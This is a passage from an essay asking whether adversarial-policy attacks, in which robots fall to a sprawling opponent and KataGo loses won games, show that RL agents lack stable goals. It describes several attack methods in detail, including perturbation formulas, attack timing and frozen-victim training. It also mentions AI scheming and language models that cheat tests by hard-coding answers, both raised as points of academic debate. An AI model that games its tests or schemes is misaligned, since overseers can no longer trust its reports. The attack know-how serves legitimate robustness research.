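# Do adversarial policies and collapse under attack show that reinforcement-learning agents lack stable goals?

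## Goals, policies and the argument from collapse

An adversarial policy is a computer player trained to beat one particular opponent. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, such players have beaten simulated robots and a Go program far stronger than any human professional, although they play badly by ordinary standards. The losing programs collapsed from skilled play into blunders that a human player would avoid. One explanation is that these programs never had a stable goal, only habits that worked in training. Another is that they had a goal but misjudged the situation. Choosing between these explanations requires looking carefully at how such programs learn and what "goal" means when applied to them.

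### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

An agent in reinforcement learning observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes, often written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in situation s. In the game-playing systems that researchers have attacked, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so as to increase the total

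r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive moments and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. A game may supply no reward at all until it ends, and then a positive number for a win and a negative one for a loss.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Theory gives a reason to expect this to produce robust players. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) cite this result in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* before showing how far a superhuman Go program falls short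 of it. The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that self-play may then fail to converge or may settle in a merely local equilibrium. Exploitability measures the shortfall as how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a policy than the value of the game under optimal play. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly, but an attacker that wins gives a lower bound.

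Researchers obtain such an attacker by freezing the agent they want to test, called the victim, and training a new agent against it. Because the victim no longer changes, it is part of the attacker's environment. If T(s, a, v) gives the situation that follows s when the attacker does a and the victim does v, the attacker faces the one-player problem T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's fixed policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning can work on that problem. The attacker can only make legal moves in the shared environment and cannot tamper with the victim's inputs. But its moves can bring about situations that are off-distribution, meaning unlike those the victim met in training. Self-play leaves many such situations unvisited because a copy of a competent agent has little reason to create them. A copy of a good runner, for example, has little reason to lie on the floor for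 a whole match.

### Three things called a goal

People who ask whether a trained agent has a goal may mean the reward its designers used to score it, the outcome an observer who watched it act would say it was pursuing, or something represented inside the agent that directs its choice of actions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named these the base objective, the behavioural objective and the mesa-objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They took "mesa" from the Greek for "below", and used it for an optimization process that arises inside a network while another process is training it.

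Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer to explain its behaviour. Arguably everything has an objective in this sense. An observer could credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this would be uninformative. A network has a mesa-objective only if it is itself an optimizer, which for Hubinger and colleagues means that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high by a criterion it explicitly represents. Whether it does so is a fact about its internal structure, so two networks could behave alike in every observed game even if only one of them runs a search.

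Their example of a maze agent shows how an agent's goal can differ from one sense to another. In training, every door is red, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so heading for anything red would earn the same reward. The agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it skilfully makes its way to the red objects, an observer would say that it seeks red things, although its trainers rewarded reaching doors. If the network plans, its internal criterion is probably redness too. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that outside its training distribution the agent skilfully pursues something other than the intended goal. If the agent instead blunders into walls, it has suffered a capability failure and no longer acts competently towards any goal. Collapse under attack looks at first like a capability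 failure.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward is a signal that strengthens certain computations in a network, and that an agent trained with it need not aim at reward. If a trainer rewards an agent whenever it drops rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever computations recognized the rubbish and moved the arm, without making the agent care about the reward signal itself. Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for reward-seekers because it selects for agents with high reward, since it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. Suppose an agent receives reward only when, and always when, it reaches a certain state, and that state contains the only red object around. Training then favours agents that seek reward no more than agents that seek the state or seek redness.

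Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without giving the agent a model of its environment. This matters here because the Go program KataGo learns by a different method, which includes searching future moves. The claim is contested even within that limit. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some readers also saw counter-evidence in language models that cheat on their tests. Turner, who also publishes as TurnTrout, has since replied that hard-coding the answers to a test is an unintended solution to the task, which differs from optimizing reward for its own sake. In slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx treats reward as subject to two opposing demands, because whatever serves as reward must be simple enough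 to work as an update signal and also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve.

This distinction matters for adversarial attacks because a win rate measures success by the reward. When an attacker lowers the win rate, the victim has failed by its trainers' standard, but it may not have failed by a standard of its own.

The dispute about collapse concerns goals in the inner sense, usually defined more loosely than the mesa-objective. A latent goal is an outcome that the agent's internal workings steer it towards, by explicit search or otherwise, even if the goal does not show in ordinary behaviour. A stable goal is a latent goal that stays the same across situations, including ones unlike those in training.

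### The argument in premises

The inference from collapse to the absence of goals runs as follows.

1. An agent with a stable goal would keep steering towards it when an opponent perturbed its situation in a way that a competent agent could handle.
2. Under attack by adversarial policies, the victims do not keep steering towards winning or towards any other outcome.
3. So these victims have no stable goal.

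The conclusion follows if both premises hold. The second goes a little beyond what anyone observes, since an agent may go on steering and fail, but the weak premise is the first. It assumes that the agent's perception, beliefs and skill survive the perturbation. An agent that steers must register where things are, predict what will follow from its actions, and carry out the action it has chosen. Write G for having a stable goal, and P, B and S for perception, beliefs and skill in working order. The defensible version of the premise is then

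if G and P and B and S, the agent keeps steering.

From the failure to steer it follows only that at least one of the four is missing.

A defender of the argument cannot answer this by pointing to the proviso about "a competent agent", because the proviso describes only what some competent agent could do in the situation, not what happened to this agent's faculties. The way adversarial policies are trained also gives a reason to doubt that those faculties were still working. The training amounts to a search for situations in which the victim's network responds badly, and a network that perceives well in nearly every situation may still perceive badly in the few that the search finds.

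The best support for the first premise as it stands comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They expect an agent with a mesa-objective to pursue it more robustly than the base objective when circumstances change, because the agent computes its behaviour from the mesa-objective. This comparison between two objectives doesn't imply that the agent will pursue either of them well when its perception fails. They also note in a footnote that they are assuming search is enough for coherent objectives, and that it remains unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

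Collapse does refute the stronger claim that the victims were ideal reasoners with a fixed goal. Extra information never has negative value for an ideally rational agent, a result that Gleave and colleagues credit to I. J. Good. Yet their robots did better against an attacker when they could not see the attacker. Many imperfect reasoners still have goals, just as a person who runs for the wrong train is still trying to reach a destination.

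### Two runners

In one of the games Gleave and colleagues used, two simulated humanoid robots face each other. The runner wins by reaching a finish line, and the blocker wins by preventing this. Suppose two runners work differently internally but do equally well against ordinary blockers.

The planner contains a representation of the finish line. At each moment it estimates where the blocker is and what the blocker will do next, predicts the results of several possible steps, and takes the step most likely to get it across the line. The habitual runner has no such representation. Its network holds many associations between joint positions, both its own and the blocker's, and movements of its limbs. Together these associations carry its body forwards past a standing opponent, because training strengthened the ones that helped it do so.

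Now the blocker drops to the floor and sticks out a leg at an angle that neither runner has met before. The planner, whose perception was formed on upright opponents, mistakes this for the start of a lunge from the left. It throws its weight to the right, which would have been the correct response to a lunge, and falls over. In the habitual runner, the unfamiliar posture triggers parts of two associations at once, one for sidestepping and one for sprinting. Its legs receive incompatible commands, and it falls over too. Both runners lose, and a film of the match would show them on the ground beside an opponent that had not touched them.

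The strength of a fall as evidence depends on the probability that a runner with only habits would fall, divided by the probability that a runner with a stable goal would. If the attacker brings down either kind of runner in nine matches out of ten, the ratio is 1 and a fall is not evidence for either explanation. If it brings down the runner with only habits in nine matches out of ten and the runner with a stable goal in six, a fall favours habits by 3 to 2. A thousand falls against the same attacker would not count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence, since they may all come from one flaw. Nobody has measured these rates in real agents, because doing so would require agents already known to have stable goals or to lack them.

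Hiding the blocker does not help tell the planner from the habitual runner either. Both reach the line, the planner because it has no odd figure to misjudge, and the habitual runner because its associations now receive only familiar input. This recovery shows that the skill of running survived the attack, but not what the skill was for. Moving the finish line is more informative. If the line is behind the runners and they can observe where it is, the planner should turn round while the habitual runner carries on forwards. Even then, a runner that carries on might have "forwards" as its goal. The same difficulty arises with agents in the video game CoinRun that run past the coin.

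### Goals as parts and goals as descriptions

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the view of goals that the example naturally suggests, on which the planner has a component that the habitual runner lacks. The paper's main target is the argument that advanced AI systems will probably scheme, that is, behave well in order to pursue ulterior ends later, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest conduct. It also contrasts goal realism, on which goals come first and explain behaviour, with goal reductionism, on which talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. Belrose and Pope defend the reductionist view, on which an agent learns a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal.

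Belrose and Pope argue that a network with a separate slot for its goal, and general machinery that could serve any goal placed there, would have to carry a lot of information irrelevant to its task. Training usually does better by specializing the whole network for the task. They also use a thought experiment to consider what would follow if an inner objective did exist. A hospital's planning system has a language model generate N possible plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's odds of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and adopts the plan with the lowest score. This system searches over plans and scores them by an explicit criterion. But they argue that if N were enormous, it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate, rather than ingenious strategies for avoiding lawsuits.

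They direct the example against goal realism, but it also weakens the argument from collapse. The hospital system's inner objective stays fixed, yet the system does not coherently pursue fewer lawsuits. If that is possible, a system's failure to pursue a goal coherently does not show that it has no inner objective. KataGo resembles the hospital system to some extent. It searches for moves that its network rates as likely to win, and Wang and colleagues found that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose.

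Reductionism about goals also changes what a collapse is evidence of. In a note, Belrose and Pope maintain that an agent's goal cannot differ unless its behaviour would differ in some possible scenario. A match against an attacker is one such scenario, so on this view the fall counts directly against the description "it aims to cross the line". The description fits the runner's behaviour in fewer situations than it had seemed to, and there is no further fact about a hidden goal to uncover. A reductionist would still distinguish the two runners, because they would behave differently if someone moved the line. How well a goal-description must fit before it is justified is a question for Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which the essay cites as related to its own view, and for the formal tests that others have built on similar ideas.

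The essay also bears on the suspicion that behaviour off-distribution is arbitrary extrapolation, fixed by accidents of training and architecture. Belrose and Pope describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalized to new problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the functions that fit all the examples vastly outnumber those that also add correctly elsewhere. Judging by that count alone, one would expect nonsense on every new problem. Networks can nevertheless fit their training data without generalizing. Other researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on unseen data, and obtained ones with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on a test. These were often close in their parameters to networks that generalize well. Ordinary training avoids them, in one case reaching 98.5%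 accuracy on the test set.

This is good evidence that what networks do with new inputs is usually far from arbitrary. But it doesn't cover inputs chosen to cause errors, which are what an adversarial policy produces. Belrose and Pope also leave open which learned patterns dominate in different kinds of unfamiliar situation. Some critics of their essay replied that a sound counting argument weights each possibility by its simplicity, and so never predicted that networks would fail to generalize. One reader valued the essay's comparison with overfitting but called its attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism". *Counting arguments in AI safety* returned to the dispute over counting in May 2026.

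### Many motives in one agent

In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed for people, the choice between one stable goal and mere habit is also too coarse. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at them. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Over many such events the person develops a shard, an influence on their decisions that contexts involving friends activate. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* extends the idea to artificial networks and defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". Once reward has strengthened them, they are more likely to activate again in similar circumstances.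 The podcast AXRP's 2023 interview with Pope framed the issue as whether superhuman AI will resemble a ruthless, coherent optimizer or a mishmash of desires that depend on context.

Under this theory, a runner in the race could have acquired one motive for gaining ground towards the line and another for keeping clear of nearby limbs. The two work together against an upright blocker. A sprawling blocker might activate the second far more strongly than any opponent in training did, so that the runner shies away and trips. This runner has no stable goal in the strict sense, because what governs its behaviour changes with the context. The conclusion of the argument from collapse would then be true, but people would be wrong to take it to mean, as they commonly do, that the agent was never aiming at anything.

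This account can fit anything an agent does, including a fall, if its proponents are free to posit a new shard for each new behaviour. It can be tested only if an agent's reward history predicts which motives the agent will have and when they will activate. Researchers have begun to look for such motives inside agents trained on mazes.

### Who draws the inference

The researchers behind the main attacks do not conclude that their victims lacked stable goals, and they do not discuss whether the victims had goals. Gleave and colleagues conclude that apparently strong policies trained by self-play can have serious failure modes that are hard to find, and they recommend using adversarial policies to find them. They describe their attackers as winning by confusing the victim. Wang and colleagues describe blind spots in their victims and conclude that improvements in capability do not always bring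 adequate robustness. Confusion and blind spots are defects of perception and judgement, and an agent can have either while its goal stays the same.

Belrose co-authored both the attack on KataGo and the essay against goal realism, but the essay does not cite the attack. Hubinger and colleagues do not make the argument from collapse, and neither does Turner, so it is safest to attribute it to none of these authors and to treat it as a reconstruction of what a reader might infer from the attacks. Its first premise resembles what Hubinger and colleagues expect of learned optimizers, but omits their hedges. Its conclusion resembles Belrose and Pope's view that agents learn heuristics tied to context, though they argue for that view from how networks train and generalize.

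## Simulated robots that fall over when an opponent lies down

Researchers first made trained agents collapse by falsifying what the agents saw. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents to play four Atari video games, among them Pong and Space Invaders, and then altered each image slightly before it reached the agent's network. They calculated the alteration as

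η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, θ the network's weights, y the probabilities the network gives to the available actions, and J a loss that grows as the network moves away from the action it favours. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases this loss, and ε limits how far the pixel moves. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more, although rounding to ordinary 8-bit pixel values would make the altered image identical to the original.

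A variant of the attack changed only a few pixels, but by large amounts. In Pong, the most damaging change added a false ball below the real one, and the paddle missed. This failure could come from an agent that aims to hit the ball but was deceived about its position, or from one that only has a habit of moving the paddle level with anything that looks like a ball. Alterations calculated for one network also made networks that had learned the game separately play worse, even if they had used a different algorithm, though the effect was less severe. The weakness is therefore not specific to one training run. It also occurs in image classifiers, which are not usually thought to have goals.

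Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose their moments. They measured how strongly an agent favours one action over another as

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

the gap between the probabilities of its most and least likely actions. In Pong the gap is small while the ball is far away, and a wrong move then costs nothing. It is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. By attacking only when the gap exceeded a threshold, Lin and colleagues lowered scores in five Atari games as much as an attack on every frame would have done, while altering about a quarter of the frames. So the agents committed themselves most firmly when points depended on the choice. An agent that steers towards scoring would do this, but so would one with only habits, because reward can teach a preference only where the choice of action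 affects it.

They also steered agents to states the attacker had chosen. A model trained on video of the game predicted the results of various sequences of actions, and a planner picked the sequence that ended nearest to the target. A doctored image then made the agent take the first action in that sequence, and the planning began again. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, this worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. The other two had several randomly moving enemies, which made the predictions less accurate. The targets were states that random actions had reached, so nobody had trained the agents to seek them. An observer who didn't know about the doctored images might have thought the agent itself was aiming for the state the attacker had chosen.

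Someone who can alter an agent's input can mislead it whatever its goals are. Adam Gleave told MIT Technology Review that he doubted attackers would break real systems by adding small amounts of noise. In the attack he and his colleagues devised, the victim's observations are all accurate, including the positions of the opponent's joints, but it still falls over. A mistaken belief is therefore harder to use as an explanation for the robots' collapse than for the Atari players', because the mistake has to arise inside the network.

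### Four games against a frozen opponent

In a paper published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, Gleave and colleagues used four games between pairs of robots in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick against another, and the goalkeeper wins if the ball stays out and the goalkeeper has stayed near the goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins if it is still standing after the other falls. Sumo Ants has the same rules for four-legged robots. Each player receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

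The victims were eleven networks that researchers at OpenAI had trained and released: one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. They had learned in pairs, against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim, which produced the one-player problem described earlier, in which T′ gives the situation after each of the attacker's moves. The victim's action v enters the attacker's reward in the same way, as R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, v, s′), where s′ is the next situation.

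An attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes but cannot inspect the victim's weights or activations. So even if it knows the physics of the game, it does not know T′ and has to learn by trial and error. Gleave and colleagues trained the attackers with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that makes successful actions more likely while limiting how far the policy shifts at each update. At the end of each match, the attacker received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and ran for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

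This reward did not favour strange behaviour. The attackers had the same bodies as normal opponents and were trained for much the same goal. The main difference was that they trained against one player that never changed.

In You Shall Not Pass, the resulting attacker never stands up. It drops to the floor in a contorted position, and the runner falls without being touched. The attacker wins 86% of matches, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) describes attackers in Kick and Defend that also stay on the ground and never touch the victim. They do better against the median kicker than any normal goalkeeper does.

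An agent that lies down in a sumo match loses at once, so the attackers kneel in a stable pose in the centre of the arena. In 88% of matches, one victim falls over while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. The attackers beat the other two victims, which were trained by the same method with different random seeds, in 62% and 45% of matches, less often than normal opponents did.

Each of these figures comes from 1,000 matches against the best of five attackers trained against that victim, so they describe the strongest attacker found rather than a typical one. The Sumo matches were also scored differently from those in the victims' training. Under the original rules, a match ended in a draw if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss so that attacks without contact could succeed. A wrestler that falls untouched may therefore be making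 a mistake that was penalized less in training than in these results.

### Strange opponents and blindfolded victims

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims fail against any unfamiliar opponent by matching them with one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, these opponents won less than 1% of matches. The researchers concluded that most victims can handle unfamiliar observations that aren't optimized to defeat them.

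The Sumo result adds little, since a robot that exerts no force will probably fall and lose whatever its opponent does. The race is more informative. A limp blocker presumably ends up on the floor, as the attacker does, yet the runner gets past it almost every time. This suggests that the runner falls because of the particular way the attacker lies on the floor. In Kick and Defend, the random and limp goalkeepers won between 30% and 50% of matches, probably because even a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses.

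The runner successfully ran past two kinds of opponent that self-play is unlikely to have produced, which is evidence against the idea that its skill fails whenever conditions differ from training. But a habit of running forwards would have carried over to these opponents just as well as a goal of reaching the line.

The researchers then hid the attacker from its victim by replacing the victim's reading of the opponent's position with a constant value typical of the start of a match. They changed neither the victim's network nor the attacker's policy. In You Shall Not Pass, which has no ties, the runner's share of wins was as follows:

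| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Opponent's position masked | 22% | 99% |

The pattern was clearest in this game, but the other games showed the same trend. The result rules out the explanation that the opponent wins by getting in the way, since a runner that cannot see the opponent's body is at least as likely to trip over it. It also shows that the runner can still run, so the fault must lie in how the runner turns the opponent's joint positions into its own movements.

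The masked runner's network has no input to signal that it cannot see, so masking gives it a constant observation of an opponent standing in a normal starting position. This observation is familiar to the runner but false for most of the match, yet against this attacker the runner does far better with it than with accurate observations.

Which runner does better also depends on the opponent, so none is best overall. Gleave compares this to rock-paper-scissors and finds it surprising, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. He notes that self-play assumes policies can be ranked this way, which may be why it didn't remove the weakness.

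### When seeing more does harm

I. J. Good's result, that an ideal reasoner never loses by looking, has a short proof. Let w be the state of the world, a an action and u(a, w) the payoff. An agent that acts without looking can expect at best

maxₐ E[u(a, w)]

If it first makes an observation x, it can expect

Eₓ[ maxₐ E[u(a, w) | x] ]

Looking cannot lower the expected payoff, because an agent that has looked can still take the action it would have taken without looking.

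Whether the runner falls short of this ideal depends on which opponents it meets. Sight is worth 31 percentage points to it against the normal blocker and costs it 85 against the attacker. If a fraction p of its opponents were attackers, sight and masking would do equally well when

31(1 − p) = 85p

which gives p ≈ 0.27. A runner that expected attackers in fewer than about a quarter of its matches would be right to prefer sight, and this one had met none in training. Averaged over matches like those it trained on, looking was useful.

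An ideal agent would do better than either row of the table. It would run as if it had seen nothing whenever it noticed its opponent sprawled on the floor, and would win about 53% of matches against the normal blocker and 99% against the attacker. The runner cannot do this because it has no way to ignore what it sees when that information makes it play worse. However, Good's result concerns what an agent expects according to its own probabilities, so an agent that had only met upright opponents could reason flawlessly from that experience and still misjudge a sprawling one.

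### Inside the victims' networks

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' networks over 20,000 timesteps against each opponent. These activations are the outputs of the network's internal units, 128 numbers at each timestep. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, with 20 clusters to the activations recorded against one normal opponent. This let them calculate how probable the activations recorded against other opponents were under the model.

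Activations were least probable against the attackers and only slightly more probable against the randomly moving opponent. Against other normal opponents, they were almost as probable as fresh data from the first normal opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as improbable as against the random opponent. The researchers also mapped the activations with t-SNE, which places similar activations close together. On the map for one of the kickers, activations against the attacker lay apart from those against a normal opponent and were more widely scattered than those against the random opponent.

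The random opponent pushed the networks' activations almost as far from normal as the attacker did, but it hardly ever won the race, so unfamiliar activations alone do not explain the falls. The kind of change must matter as well as its size. The analysis also treated the activations as a cloud of points and did not look for units that track the finish line or the opponent's actions. Looking for such units would be the direct way to learn whether a goal survives while perception fails.

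The attack worked much less well on the ants than on the humanoid wrestlers. Through its joint positions, an attacker controls 24 of the numbers in a humanoid victim's input but only 15 in an ant's. Gleave and colleagues had expected victims to be more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of these numbers, as seems to be true of image classifiers. Comparing two bodies cannot establish this, and four legs are probably steadier than two, which would also protect the ants.

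On either explanation, the comparison weakens the argument that collapse shows an agent has no goal. The ants and the humanoids learned the same game by the same method. Anyone making that argument would have to say that the ants acquired goals and the humanoids did not, when the difference in their behavior probably comes from the opponent's joints or the victim's legs.

### Retraining the runner

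The obvious defence is to train the victim further against its attacker. Gleave and colleagues trained two versions of the runner for another 20 million timesteps, one against the attacker alone and the other against a mixture of the attacker and a normal blocker. The attacker's win rate fell to around 10% against both. The version trained only against the attacker lost its skill against the normal blocker. The version trained on the mixture mostly kept that skill, though in the same set of tests the normal blocker won 57% of matches against it, up from 48% before the extra training.

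The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners and found new attackers that won at least as often as the original attacker had. The new attackers also beat the original runner, but they won differently, by lying prone and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining protects against confusion, since the attackers had to resort to physical interference. Tripping over a body is also a more ordinary failure than falling with nothing in the way. It shows a lack of agility and gives little reason to doubt that the runner is trying to get past.

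A relatively small amount of training was thus enough for the runner to reach the line again against the first attacker. This repair should be quick whether the runner had an intact goal or only a set of habits, because training would only have to correct its misjudgement of the sprawling attacker in the first case, or weaken the habit that the attacker triggered in the second.

The forgetting is harder to explain if the runner works out its steps from a general grasp of where bodies are and how they move. Such a runner should be able to learn about one new posture without losing its skill against upright opponents. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may rely on features that help against a normal opponent but are easy to manipulate. This points to narrow perception or narrow skill, and a runner with either limitation could still have a goal.

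### A deceived runner or a tripped reflex

Either of the imagined runners from earlier could have lost to the first attacker. The real runner may have misjudged the sprawling figure and lost its balance responding to a threat that wasn't there, or the figure's posture may have set off a reflex. The attacker's 86% win rate and the runner's recovery under masking don't show which happened.

If the runner mistook the sprawling figure for a familiar threat, such as a lunge, its network should respond much as it does to that threat. Instead, the networks' activations were unlike those that normal opponents produce, and on the kicker's map they were widely scattered. This looks more like a complete breakdown in the network's estimates than a definite false belief, although a false estimate might involve only a few of the 128 numbers, and this kind of analysis could miss it. A breakdown in perception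 would not settle whether the agent had a goal.

Kick and Defend gives slightly better evidence than You Shall Not Pass that the agents pursue a goal. In You Shall Not Pass, the two humanoids start face to face, so a masked runner can win simply by going forwards. In Kick and Defend, the kicker, the goalkeeper and the ball start in random positions, so a masked kicker must still adjust to the ball to score. Masking helped in this game too, which suggests that the behaviour that survives the attack is more flexible than a fixed sequence of movements. It could still be a learned table of responses to different ball positions, and the experiment did not test kickers with the goalposts moved.

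When AXRP introduced its interview with Gleave in 2020, it described the attackers as exploiting a "bug" in one specific opponent. The word fits the view that the runner kept its goal but was deceived, since a bug in a working program leaves the program's purpose intact. But that purpose is ordinarily the programmer's, and the dispute is over whether the runner has one of its own.

### Lost teammates and self-sabotage

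More recent attacks have spread to teams, traffic and cooperative games, where a victim can fail for reasons unrelated to confusion. Even in two-player games, why the victim loses depends largely on what the attacker learns to do. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the attacker's reward and revises it after each round of training. For humanoid sumo, the reward includes penalties for tilting and bonuses for destabilizing the opponent. An attacker trained on this reward partly learns to wrestle well, so its wins are weaker evidence that the victim misjudged anything.

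Another part of their method comes closer to testing misjudgement. It identifies the moments when replacing the victim's action with a random one would hurt the victim most. At those moments, the attacker earns extra reward for changing the victim's actions as much as possible while changing the victim's observations as little as possible.

In team games, an attacker who controls one player can do damage just by making it play badly. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to an earlier attack that took over one member of a cooperating team. The team might have failed because the compromised agent misled its teammates, or only because they had lost its help. In their own experiments, making one team member act at random severely raised the failure rate. Showing that the teammates were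 misled would therefore require comparing the compromised agent with one that does nothing useful.

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking through bystanders that belong to no side. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the bystanders cut the victims' win rate from 100% to 4% in a one-on-one battle and from 95% to 8% in an eight-on-eight battle. In a simulated motorway, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. But the bystanders earn reward when the victims take damage or are delayed in their task, and a car can delay others by driving in front of them. Peng and colleagues compared victims with and without the attack, so we can't tell how much harm randomly moving bystanders would have done, or whether the victims would have fared better if they couldn't see the bystanders.

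In games that are not zero-sum, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss, an attacker can also succeed by lowering both players' rewards. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, defined as behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentives in the underlying game. Its simplest example is a cooperative game in which one of the attacker's options gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does. An attacker trained to minimize the victim's reward always picks that option, and its success reveals no flaw in the victim.

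This objection doesn't apply to the robot results because those games are zero-sum, so an attacker that lowers the victim's reward raises its own. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game like driving.

Lauffer and colleagues exclude self-sabotage by requiring the attacker to play a strategy that would be the best response to at least one possible partner. They compared attacks in a game where two players collect red or green coins and earn reward when their colours match. An attacker without this requirement drove every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins. A victim trained by self-play, which had averaged 0.98 in training, still earned 0.96 against an attacker that met the requirement. It earned only 0.16 against another version of the attack, which looks for partners with whom the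 victim does badly but a second agent does well. Of these three results, only the last shows a collapse in the strict sense, because the second agent did well in the same situation.

Lauffer and colleagues found a similar weakness in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with an attacker that obeyed the requirement. The victim had learned to circle the kitchen clockwise and relied on its partner to do the same. The attacker went counterclockwise, and the two blocked each other. A sensible partner might well do the same, so the failure is the victim's own. The cause could be a false expectation about the partner or a routine that works in only one direction, and the low score is compatible with both.

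## KataGo's early passes and lost circular groups

In the robot experiments, observers had to guess from a fall how the victim had interpreted its opponent's behavior. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu published in 2019, outputs an estimate of its chance of winning along with its moves. When it loses, observers can compare that estimate with the result to see whether it evaluated the position wrongly or evaluated it correctly and chose a bad move.

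### Capture, territory and passing

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point, or intersection, of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

The players compete for territory. Under the scoring that Wang and colleagues used, a player gets one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, so the game can't end in a tie.

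A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. People usually stop while a few hopeless stones remain in enemy territory, agree that these are dead, and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on. Programs can't negotiate, so computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board more or less as it stands.

### How KataGo chooses a move

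KataGo's neural network takes the board and the rules in force as input and has two main outputs. The policy output estimates the probability that each legal move, including a pass, is the right one. The value output estimates how likely KataGo is to win. Without search, KataGo chooses its move from the policy output alone.

With search, it builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and the number of steps it spends on this is its number of visits. Each visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet. Where it is KataGo's turn in a position x, the walk goes to the next position c that has the highest

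V̄(c) + α · π(c | x) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V̄(c) is the average value estimate over c and every position explored below it, π(c | x) is the probability the policy output gives to the move leading to c, S is the number of positions explored at or below a point in the tree, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turn, the walk goes to the position that minimizes V̄(c) minus the same second term, because the opponent prefers positions that are worse for KataGo.

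Suppose α is 1 and the search has explored 100 continuations, 80 after move A and 20 after move B. The policy output gives A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.1, but the average value is 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B. The formula gives A a score of 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57, and B a score of 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/21, or about 0.60. So the search explores B next, although the policy output gives A a higher probability. When the search ends, KataGo picks a move at random, with more weight on moves the search explored more often. It therefore tends to play moves with high estimated winning chances, and the policy output mainly affects which moves the search explores.

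If a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result, calculated from the rules, instead of the network's estimate.

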